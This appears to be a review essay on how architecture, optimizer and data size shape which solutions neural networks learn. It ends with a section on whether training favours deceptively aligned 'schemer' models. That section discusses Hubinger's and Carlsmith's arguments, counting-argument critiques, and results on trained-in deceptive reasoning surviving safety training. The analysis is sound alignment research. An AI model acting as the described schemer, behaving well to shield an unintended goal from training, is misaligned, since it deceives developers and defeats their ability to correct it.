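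The test accuracy with the largest g among perfect fits is what guess-and-check would almost always produce. The base network had one convolutional layer and 64 hidden units. The deeper one had a second convolutional layer, and the wider one had 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. Each cell below gives the typical accuracy of random fits, the accuracy after gradient descent on the full training set, and the gap in percentage points:

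| Data | Network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Base | 28.5%, 58.7% (30.2) | 66.6%, 83.2% (16.6) | 75.0%, 88.5% (13.5) |
| Digits | Deeper | 29.5%, 55.2% (25.7) | 70.5%, 78.8% (8.3) | 72.9%, 85.5% (12.6) |
| Digits | Wider | 30.9%, 59.5% (28.6) | 68.7%, 84.1% (15.4) | 77.1%, 89.0% (11.9) |
| Clothing | Base | 31.7%, 58.8% (27.1) | 62.1%, 76.5% (14.4) | 67.3%, 76.4% (9.1) |
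| Clothing | Deeper | 32.4%, 53.6% (21.2) | 61.5%, 72.8% (11.3) | 65.6%, 71.0% (5.4) |
| Clothing | Wider | 33.4%, 61.2% (27.8) | 62.0%, 77.5% (15.5) | 68.1%, 79.6% (11.5) |

Gradient descent outperformed random fitting every time, but the gap generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture accounts for more of the result as data increase. The range of test accuracies among random fits also narrowed with more data.

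Gradient descent's lead in accuracy shrinks partly because both methods get closer to 100%. On digits, the base network's random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained networks with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Measured by this ratio of errors, gradient descent's advantage grew on digits for all three networks and shrank only on clothing.

The effects of size also differ from those that Peleg and Hein found. Random fits did slightly better in the wider network in five of the six comparisons, by at most 2.4 points. The extra layer helped random fits in three comparisons and hurt them in three, but it hurt the trained networks in all six. The harm from depth in these networks therefore seems to come mostly from training, perhaps partly because their two-valued weights make them awkward to train by gradient descent.

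### Typical solutions that beat gradient descent

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that typical solutions can perform better on test data than trained ones. (This is a different Yang from the one who developed μP.) They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as energy, then used versions of the Wang-Landau method to estimate the volume of weight space with each combination of training loss and test performance. "Entropy" is the logarithm of that volume.

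For a network with 362 weights and 250 images of digits, the highest-volume solutions scored about 76%, compared with 68% for SGD at the same training loss. High-volume solutions also did at least as well as SGD at separating two spirals of points, predicting house prices and predicting a property of polymers from their chemical formulas.

This advantage shrank as networks widened. When predicting a spiral-shaped function from 250 points, it was clear at width 30 and gone at width 1,000, where the network had about a million weights. (The comparison there was with Adam because SGD did much worse.) On house prices, it had almost disappeared at width 100. As in Peleg and Hein's results, extra width improved gradient descent relative to a typical solution. The binary networks followed this pattern on clothing but not on digits, where the wider version's lead over random fits was smaller than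 the base version's.

High-volume solutions may differ from trained ones even when both generalize perfectly. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared them on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. After the networks memorized new, noisy data, the high-volume ones kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75%. The high-volume networks also had weights of higher effective rank. This fits poorly with the conjecture of Huh and colleagues that low rank is common because it fills so much of parameter space, although they measured the rank of features rather than weights and compared networks of different depths.

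### Why the studies disagree

Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflict to the amount of data, because Peleg and Hein used few examples and Yang and colleagues used more. This can't be the whole explanation, because typical solutions still beat SGD on one of the spiral tasks, which had only 40 training points. On digits, typical solutions won with 250 images in Yang and colleagues' experiment but lost by 8 to 17 points with 300 images in the binary networks.

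The studies also used different standards for fitting the data. Guess-and-check accepts a network that gets every training image barely right, and so did the count for binary networks. Yang and colleagues compared solutions with the same low training loss and limited the size of the weights, so their typical solutions had to be confident as well as correct. In their first spiral task, the accuracy of typical solutions rose sharply as the required loss fell. Gradient descent may therefore outperform guess-and-check largely because it keeps increasing confidence after it has fitted the data. Nobody has tested this by applying both standards to the same networks, and the studies also differed in architecture and type of weight.

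The effects of width and depth on random fits are harder to reconcile:

| Task | Effect of width on random fits | Effect of depth on random fits |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes of images, up to 32 examples (Peleg and Hein) | Almost none | Worse |
| Ten classes of images, binary weights (Pakman and colleagues) | Slightly better | Mixed |
| Matrix factorization | Worse | Better |

The last row comes from theory. Matrix factorization means recovering a matrix as a product of others, as a deep linear network does. Depth could help because products of many random matrices tend to have low effective rank, which helps if the target matrix also has low rank. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, also found that typical solutions improved with depth in small networks that separated two spirals. The architecture's contribution therefore depends on the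 task, and these experiments don't support a general rule about width or depth.

They are also very different from language models. The longest analysis of a binary network took 645 hours with 600 small images. For the polymer task, Yang and colleagues started from a pretrained transformer that reads chemical formulas, but sampled only the small network on top of it. None of these studies sampled a network that had to learn from ordinary text, so they can't show whether the more abstract features of larger language models come from architecture or from training.

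### Generalizing well depends on the test

Pakman and colleagues object to volume as a basic explanation of generalization. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the test data as well as on the network and its training set. On the coloured digits, the weight settings that classify by colour fill the same volume whatever the test. They count as good solutions if the test colours match the training colours, and as bad ones if the test set has the colours swapped. The claim that good solutions fill most of the space therefore just means that the rule with the most volume does well on the chosen test.

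They argue that simplicity bias is the more basic idea, because the map from parameters to functions gives each function a probability before anyone chooses a test. This seems right, but it doesn't make the experiments circular. Once the test is fixed, the volume hypothesis still makes a testable prediction, that random and trained networks perform alike, and this prediction failed in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

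The objection does limit what the experiments show about abstract features. All of them tested networks on the same kind of data as the training data, so a random network and a trained one could differ in accuracy even if they relied equally on a surface feature. Running guess-and-check on a few coloured digits, then testing with the colours swapped, would measure how often random networks follow colour. Repeating this at several widths and depths, with trained networks for comparison, would show whether size changes that preference through the architecture or through gradient descent.

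## How does more data change which solution is preferred?

More training data can make a network switch from one rule to another, even with the same architecture and optimizer. One theory treats learning as compression and predicts that a network will learn a more complex rule once correcting the simpler rule's errors takes more bits than describing the extra complexity. More data should therefore move a network from a shortcut to a robust rule, and later perhaps to a rule that exploits every peculiarity of the training set. More data doesn't cause such a switch if the rules agree on all of it.

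### What a rule costs

Suppose someone wants to send the labels of a training set in as few bits as possible to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a rule for predicting the labels, followed by corrections. A complicated rule takes more bits to transmit but needs fewer corrections. Marty and colleagues propose that training ends near the rule p with the smallest total

L(p) + N × D(p).

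L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p, and N is the number of training examples. D(p) is the rule's excess error, meaning the extra bits of correction it needs per example compared with the best possible predictions. Choosing the rule with the smallest total, L(p) + N·D(p), is a form of the minimum description length principle. Gradient descent never calculates this total, so the preference is implicit.

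Take three rules: a shortcut, a robust rule that holds everywhere, and a rule that exploits every cue in the environments where the data were collected. With the costs in the column headings, the totals in bits are:

| Examples | Shortcut (100 bits, 0.1 per example) | Robust rule (1,000 bits, 0.01 per example) | Every cue (10,000 bits, 0.001 per example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,010 | 10,001 |
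| 10,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 10,010 |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 2,000 | 10,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,100 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 101,000 | 20,000 |

The robust rule is preferred only between 10,000 and 1,000,000 examples. Each limit is the difference in description length between two rules divided by the difference in their excess error, which gives 900/0.09 for the lower limit and 9,000/0.009 for the upper. This range would not exist if the rule that uses every cue took only 1,050 bits, because that rule would overtake the shortcut at about 9,600 examples, before the robust rule could.

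### The coloured-digit experiment

Marty and colleagues tested this on a version of the coloured digits with three cues:

- The digit's shape determined the label, although in some runs the researchers flipped a share of the labels at random.
- The digit's colour depended on the label and on which of two environments the image belonged to. Low digits were green and high ones red in one environment, and the reverse in the other. If 75% of images came from one environment, a rule based on colour was right 75% of the time.
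- The watermark, mentioned in the first section, came from a separate bank of random patterns in each environment. A network that memorized the patterns could work out the environment, and then use the colour to get every label right, even the flipped ones.

To estimate a rule's description length, they shuffled the other cues so that only that rule's cue was informative, then trained networks on more and more examples. As in the earlier estimate for the Pythia models, the description length was the total number of extra bits needed to correct a network's predictions while it was learning, compared with the finished network. If a network needs 0.5 extra bits on each of its first 1,000 examples and none after that, the rule's description length is 500 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

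In one scenario, colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, shape always did, and there was no watermark. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In a second scenario, the two environments were equally common, so colour was useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels and gave each environment 50 watermark patterns. Networks then relied on shape when they had fewer examples and on the watermark when they had more. In both scenarios, the switch happened near the predicted number of examples.

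The researchers then varied the reliability of the cues and the size of the watermark banks. Networks abandoned colour sooner when it was less reliable, and kept using shape for longer when there were more watermarks to memorize. Across these variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, relying partly on each cue near the crossing point, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change.

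No single experiment produced all three rules in turn, because the two ends of the window came from separate scenarios. The test is also somewhat circular, since the estimates came from the same kind of network whose behaviour they were used to predict. The results are good evidence that how fast a network learns each cue alone, together with the cue's reliability, predicts which one it will use when both are present. They don't show that networks favour rules that are short in some more general language.

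Until recently, only an informal argument supported using this excess to measure the description length of a network's weights, because the bits that a sender transmits encode labels, not weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proved that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected excess is at least as large as the description length of its weights, in a code based on the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces. The excess is therefore only an upper limit, and it can overstate one rule's description length more than another's, so the estimates may rank two rules incorrectly.

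### How more data can undermine a robust rule

In the second scenario, reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate number of examples and then fell. The rule that replaced it made better predictions on images like the training images, but it would fail on images with unfamiliar watermarks. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting data can sometimes keep a network using a robust rule, because with fewer examples the more complex rule's better predictions don't outweigh its added complexity.

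That would be hard to use in practice because nobody knows in advance where the window ends. Collecting data from more environments seems safer. It should make shortcuts less reliable, so the network switches to the robust rule sooner. It should also give the network more local patterns to memorize, so it switches away from the robust rule later.

The theory predicts which rule training selects, but not whether that rule is good. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that classical generalization guarantees apply to simple classes of models, and that calling an individual model simple doesn't provide the same guarantee. The colour rule is the simplest of the three here, but it fails when someone swaps the colours.

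### More examples or more informative ones

If colour and shape both predict every label, the two rules need the same corrections. The difference in their excess error is zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by a larger N. A million examples of green low digits and red high digits therefore favour shape no more than a thousand do.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves something similar for a network with one hidden layer. The true task is to tell whether two yes-or-no inputs differ, but another feature also predicts the answer and needs only a weighted sum. When this simpler feature's correlation with the answer is as strong as possible, it inevitably dominates. Wolnitza and Dellen argued informally that, with their dots and symbols, two perfect cues create two equally deep minima in the loss, and training ends in the one it can reach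 in fewer steps.

Only examples on which the rules disagree can justify the more expensive rule. Suppose that shape is always right and costs 900 bits more than colour, and that the colour rule's predictions allow for its known error rate. The theory then gives these switching points:

| Share of examples in which colour is wrong | Examples needed to switch to shape | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|
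| 10% | 1,900 | 190 |
| 1% | 11,100 | 111 |
| 0.1% | 78,900 | 79 |
| 0% | No number is enough | – |

The number of examples needed varies about 40-fold, while the number of exceptions varies only 2.4-fold. A dataset of 2,000 images with a high proportion of exceptions can therefore affect which solution is preferred as much as one of 79,000 with a low proportion.

One exception isn't enough here, because a network can keep the colour rule and treat a red 3 as noise. In other situations, a single example can settle which rule is correct. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that starts with many equally likely rules. If there are 1,024 of them and only one gives the observed label, that example removes all 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule. The example can eliminate the other 1,023 because none of the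 rules allows for errors. The paper also points out that a rule that helps on only a small share of inputs lowers the average loss only slightly, which is why it takes so much data for rare exceptions to justify a more complex rule.

Data that fits two rules equally well can't force a network to switch between them, but other data can change how easily the network can use each one. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa, pretrained on different amounts of text, on tasks in which a surface feature and a linguistic feature predicted the label equally well. The models learned to represent both kinds of feature from relatively little text, but they began to prefer the linguistic ones only after more than a billion words of pretraining. The preference grew stronger with more pretraining, though it varied a lot between pairs of features.

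The fine-tuning tasks were equally ambiguous for every version, so the change in preference came from pretraining. Marty and colleagues suggest this happens because a pretrained model already contains much of what a complex rule needs, so the rule takes fewer additional bits to learn.

### Counting effective parameters

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, leads to a similar trade-off. It describes a Bayesian learner, which gives every weight setting a probability according to how well it fits the data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, set out the result. With n examples, the learner favours the region of weight space around the solution with the smallest value of

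n × loss + λ log n.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. For small ε, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

If the loss is w², a single weight w has to stay within √ε of zero to keep the loss within ε, so λ is 1/2. With k independent weights of this kind, λ is k/2. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that this is the standard case in statistics, where describing a model takes about (k/2) log n.

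Neural networks differ from this standard case because many of their weights add less to λ. A weight that has no effect on the output adds nothing. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero than w², λ is only 1/4. If the loss is (uv)², the two weights together give a λ of 1/2 instead of 1, because either can vary freely when the other is zero. Two solutions in the same network can therefore have very different values of λ, even though they have the same number of parameters.

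*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this to description length. With n examples, differences in loss much smaller than 1/n don't matter in practice, so the weights only need to be specified to that tolerance. The acceptable region fills a share of weight space of about n^(−λ), so specifying it takes a description of length about λ log n. This restates the volume argument of earlier sections, since solutions that fill more of the space have shorter descriptions. A rule's description also gets slowly longer as the amount of data grows, because more data justify more precise weights.

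Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, and its λ is 10 lower. The simple solution is preferred as long as n/log n is below 10/0.01 = 1,000, or up to about 9,100 examples. If its λ is 100 lower, it is preferred up to about 117,000 examples.

Urdshals and colleagues also estimated λ for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with a higher estimated λ tended to be harder to compress without making their predictions worse. Nobody knows the true λ of such large models, so this shows only that two approximate measures of complexity tend to agree.

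### General solutions that fade

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this trade-off to explain why some transformers learn a general solution and then lose it. Each training sequence listed 16 inputs with their outputs, which were generated by one linear formula plus noise. The model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The formulas came from a fixed set of M formulas. A model could memorize the set and work out which one each sequence used, or fit a new formula to each sequence, which also works for formulas outside the set.

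When the number of formulas, M, was small, models memorized them without first approaching the general solution. With between 16 and 128 formulas, models moved toward the general solution first and later switched to memorizing. With 362 or more, they kept the general solution until training ended. As the theory predicts, the estimated λ of the memorizing models rose with M and passed that of the general solution around the point where models first began to approach the general solution before memorizing. Unexpectedly, it stopped rising once M exceeded 32.

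Longer training and a greater variety of formulas both count as "more data", but longer training pushed these models toward memorizing, while greater variety pushed them toward the general solution.

The theory predicts that memorizing is always preferred eventually, and Carroll and colleagues don't know why this didn't happen above 362 formulas. The models may have lacked the capacity or needed longer training. The theory also describes Bayesian learners, and gradient descent may lead to different solutions. In Pakman and colleagues' binary networks, however, more data generally narrowed the gap in accuracy between random and trained solutions.

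Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two kinds of solution in three tasks. In one, a model had to predict the next ball drawn from an urn. It could memorize the urns used in training or just count the balls drawn so far. They estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data with ordinary software. After they fitted three constants for each setting, their equation closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training. The equation also implies that the switch to memorizing can take extremely long if the two strategies make nearly the same predictions, which may be what happened above 362 formulas.

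### Where model size enters

Network size doesn't appear explicitly in either trade-off, so it can matter only by changing how heavily the rules are penalized, how well they fit, or which rules are available.

A larger network may learn complex rules from fewer examples. If it needed half as many examples to switch to each more complex rule in the three-rule example, it would prefer the robust rule between 5,000 and 500,000 examples. With 7,000 examples, it would use the robust rule while the smaller network still used the shortcut. With 700,000, it would use every cue while the smaller network still used the robust rule. The larger network would therefore look more abstract in the first experiment and less abstract in the second. Marty and colleagues used one small network throughout, with two hidden layers of 256 units, so they didn't test this.

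Size could also make memorizing in particular easier. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened some layers of their transformers, the models memorized more. In their formula, the penalty on complexity shrank as width grew. They inferred this penalty from the models' behaviour, so its decrease may partly reflect a greater capacity to store the training tasks rather than a weaker preference for simplicity. Either explanation would fit Sobotka and colleagues' finding that larger models made less use of an invented family tree when the data stayed fixed.

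In other cases, a small network can't represent the robust rule. A wide but shallow transformer might have enough capacity to memorize but too few layers to compute a structural rule. In the three-rule example, such a network would keep using the shortcut until it had 100,000 training examples, then switch directly to the rule that uses every cue. Adding layers would create a range of dataset sizes where the network prefers the robust rule, without changing its preferences among the rules it could already represent.

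More computing power can also make an abstraction less necessary. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell, but one with limited power does better to learn what kinds of objects form and how they move.

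Developers usually increase data and model size together. More data favors rules that are harder to learn, and if larger models also learn those rules more easily, both changes make the network more likely to learn them. Rules that are hard to learn aren't always abstract, though, as the watermarks show.

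## What do these theories imply about which goals training selects?

More than one goal can fit the same training data, just as more than one rule fits the coloured digits. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They care about inductive bias because a more capable system might acquire a wrong goal in the same way, then act on it where mistakes are hard to undo.

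Moving the coin separates the two goals, as a red 3 separates colour from shape. Hubinger worries more about a case in which varied data don't help. A deceptively aligned model, also called a schemer, has a goal its developers didn't intend, understands how training works, and behaves well so that training won't change that goal. It gets the same training score as a model with the intended goal, so only inductive bias can determine which of the two training produces.

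### The argument from simplicity

Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough that a successful model has to understand fully what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then do perfectly:

- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal written into its weights.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of doing what certain people want, and uses its knowledge of the world to work out what that is.
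- A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal, such as gaining gold coins for ever, and does what its developers want in order to get through training.

Hubinger then treats a model's description length as a sum:

length of model = length of world knowledge + length of planning procedure + length of goal.

Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive models all need roughly the same knowledge and planning ability, so the main difference is how long a description each model's goal requires. The internally aligned model needs a full description of what the developers want. The corrigibly aligned model needs a description of whose wishes count, precise enough to hold in every training situation. The deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including the one with the shortest description. More complicated developer aims therefore lengthen the descriptions for the two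 aligned models but not for the deceptive one.

Hubinger doesn't know how large the difference is. If each extra bit halves a model's chances, a 10-bit difference makes the deceptive model about 1,000 times as likely, which a modest change to training might offset. Offsetting a 10,000-bit difference would probably require a fundamentally different way of training.

This argument assumes that training reaches much the same solution whatever path it takes. Hubinger argues separately about the case where the path matters. In that case, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal early in training, such as "go right", while it also learns about the world. Eventually it has learned more about what its developers want than those substitutes capture. Correcting the substitutes takes many small steps, each with less benefit than the last, whereas a single change can turn one into a long-term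 goal, after which the model's own planning leads it to behave well. Hubinger expects deception under either assumption, though he expects it less when the training objective is as simple as predicting text.

### How much could a simpler goal save?

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith separates three meanings of "simple" in this argument. The first, which Hubinger uses, is how short the model's algorithm would be if rewritten in a language like Python. The second is how few parameters the network needs for the algorithm. The third calls whichever option is more probable simpler, which makes the argument circular. Carlsmith finds the parameter meaning the most useful, since a goal that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to improve the model's score.

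Carlsmith then estimates the saving for a model with a trillion parameters. If it uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. A goal that avoided the concept of honesty would therefore save at most a millionth of the model. But a deceptive model also needs that concept to imitate an honest model, so it saves only on the parameters that turn a concept it already has into a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal could save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

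Deception also requires extra computation. The model has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and to keep checking whether it can safely stop behaving well. Carlsmith imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input and spends ten of them deciding to behave well. That takes 0.1% of its computation, while having a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. Carlsmith's best guess is that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal, but that both could be too small to matter compared with factors such as when developers happen to stop training.

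The comparison is uncertain because nobody knows how gradient descent trades off parameters against computation. The model might also store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out each time. Carlsmith points out that storing the conclusion would use extra parameters, and that gradient descent might then keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it.

A stronger reason to doubt the simplicity argument is that it predicts goals that seem unlikely. If training strongly favors simple goals and the path it takes doesn't affect the result, it should produce the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith's example is "maximize hydrogen", which training would produce even if it had been entirely about gold coins. A model with a more complex goal would also have little reason to deceive, because training would keep simplifying its goal however well it behaved.

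Hubinger agrees that deception takes extra computation but expects this to matter less as models grow, partly because of the inference from double descent discussed earlier. Penalizing computation may not help. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that if a model itself searches for algorithms, the fastest search will tend to find ones that are easy to specify. A penalty on computation could therefore reintroduce the preference for simplicity in the model's own search.

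### Counting functions or counting weights

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals rather than their simplicity. Far more goals would lead a model to behave well for instrumental reasons than would lead it to value good behavior for its own sake, so training will probably produce a goal of the first kind.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, each of which has 19,999 possible answers. Of all the functions that fit those 992 problems, the share that also gets at least half of the others right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet trained networks do learn to add, even though they could also fit the training data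 without generalizing. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data.

Belrose and Pope add that the argument from counting functions predicts worse generalization in larger networks, whereas under μP wider networks never do worse. The usual trend does contradict the prediction, but "never" is too strong, because ensembles of narrow networks did better on wrongly labelled images in Vyas and colleagues' experiments.

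Hubinger replied that a sound argument counts programs or weight settings, not functions. Simple functions have many more implementations than complicated ones, as in the earlier 20-bit toy count, so implementations of rules that generalize can easily outnumber those of lookup tables. The comparison with overfitting therefore doesn't refute an argument that counts this way.

The reply defends the form of the argument but doesn't establish its conclusion. The argument now depends on more weight settings implementing deceptive models than honest ones, and nobody has counted either. When a critic suggested basing the count on the neural tangent kernel or a similar theory of wide networks, Hubinger welcomed the idea but said such low-level properties are hard to connect to something like deception.

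The coin game also shows that counting the goals that fit the training data is little help in predicting which one training selects. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent seek the coin. Countless strange goals would also have fitted those episodes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) includes in its statement of counting arguments the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, and an inductive bias can be such a reason.

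Belrose and Pope think that the known biases of networks count against deception. Networks tend to learn smooth functions, but a deceptive model has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that nobody can stop it. Deep networks also tend to act like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Neither point is decisive, because a small change in the input can be a large change in a learned feature such as "this is a test", and a model that writes out its reasoning can spread a long chain over many passes through the network. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but justifying an estimate that low requires evidence against scheming as well as rebuttals of the arguments for it.

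### From functions to goals

The theorems in earlier sections are about kernels, ranks, volumes of weight space and numbers of bits, and none of them defines a goal. Hubinger's sum treats the model as having a separate part that holds its goal, so the goal has its own length. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a part, because networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable pieces. They think a goal is just a description of a pattern in behaviour. Carlsmith also warns that goals may not separate cleanly from the rest of a model. If they don't, the last term of the sum has no definite value, and instrumental reasoning may add to the other terms.

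A deceptive model and an honest one behave differently on some inputs, so one could compare the whole functions they compute instead of their goals. But measuring a function's complexity as Mingard and colleagues did requires its output on every input, and for a language model, the inputs that matter include situations nobody has yet constructed.

Code length is also a poor guide to what is simple for a network. A program that repeats one operation a million times may be two lines long, but a network with 100 layers can't run the loop in a single pass and might have to store the results instead. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, 2024) finds that networks with random weights tend towards a level of complexity set by their architecture. This level need not be low, but common components such as the max(0, ·) step make it low.

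People often cite a theorem as evidence that networks have a general bias toward simplicity. It puts an upper limit on a function's probability under random weights, and that limit falls exponentially with the function's complexity. Louis (2024) points out that the limit also holds when every function is equally likely, so the theorem doesn't establish a bias without measurements like those of Mingard and colleagues. Even a measured bias may not carry over to goals. Simple rules predict well because the world is fairly regular, but Carlsmith observes that there is no true goal in the world that a bias toward simplicity could help find.

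Some researchers think these theories describe networks at too low a level to answer this question. In a forum discussion about steering how language models generalize, a commenter objected that "inductive bias" usually refers to something much lower-level than scheming. The researcher who had proposed the work agreed, and preferred to run experiments on how models' tendencies generalize.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are more hopeful about a connection. They argue that patterns in the data shape the algorithms inside a model, and that those algorithms determine what it does in new situations. To illustrate, they apply the trade-off between loss and complexity from singular learning theory to a simple misaligned solution and a complex aligned one. With too little data, a Bayesian learner prefers the misaligned solution, even if aligned behaviour is the unique best fit. But they choose which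 solution to call aligned, and the mathematics would be the same if the labels were swapped. They also concede that the understanding they want may not be achievable.

### What each theory would predict

Suppose that biases among functions do carry over to goals. The theories then suggest different things:

| Theory | Goal that training would favour | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy training | One built from features already prominent after pretraining | Extra width at a fixed output scale ties the goal more closely to pretraining |
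| Feature learning | The one with the strongest signal in the training data | Under μP, little early in training, though wide networks may later learn weaker signals |
| Low rank from depth | No clear preference | Extra layers can make longer reasoning possible |
| Weight volume | The one that the most weight settings implement | None in the simplest count, a stronger preference for simple goals in some others |
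| Description length | The shortest one, if all fit equally well | Depends on whether size makes complex goals easier to learn |

The description-length account is closest to Hubinger's argument, and it explains why more data might not help. If the deceptive model and the honest one make identical predictions in training, extra examples don't favour either, just as they don't favour colour or shape when both predict every label.

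The predictions conflict most over model size. Hubinger expects larger models to favour simplicity more strongly, which would make deception more likely. If networks of different widths learn the same features in the same order, a small model's goal should be a good predictor of a large one's, at least when both train on the same data. And if larger networks need fewer examples to learn complicated rules, deceptive models should gain less of an advantage from having a simple goal.

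Carlsmith's estimates support the same conclusion if extended to larger models. Doubling both width and depth gives a network about eight times as many parameters but only twice as many sequential steps. The 50 parameters that a simple goal saves become an eighth as large a share of the model, while the ten steps of extra reasoning become half as large a share of its computation. Deception's advantage would then shrink more than its disadvantage as models grow.

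A larger model could still be more likely to deceive without any change in preference. A small model may be unable to work out that behaving well now serves a later goal, and growth would remove this restriction bias. Hubinger also reports that when researchers deliberately trained deceptive reasoning into language models, later safety training removed it from small models but not from large ones. As a critic replied, this shows how well such reasoning survives once trained in, but is little evidence about whether training would select it.
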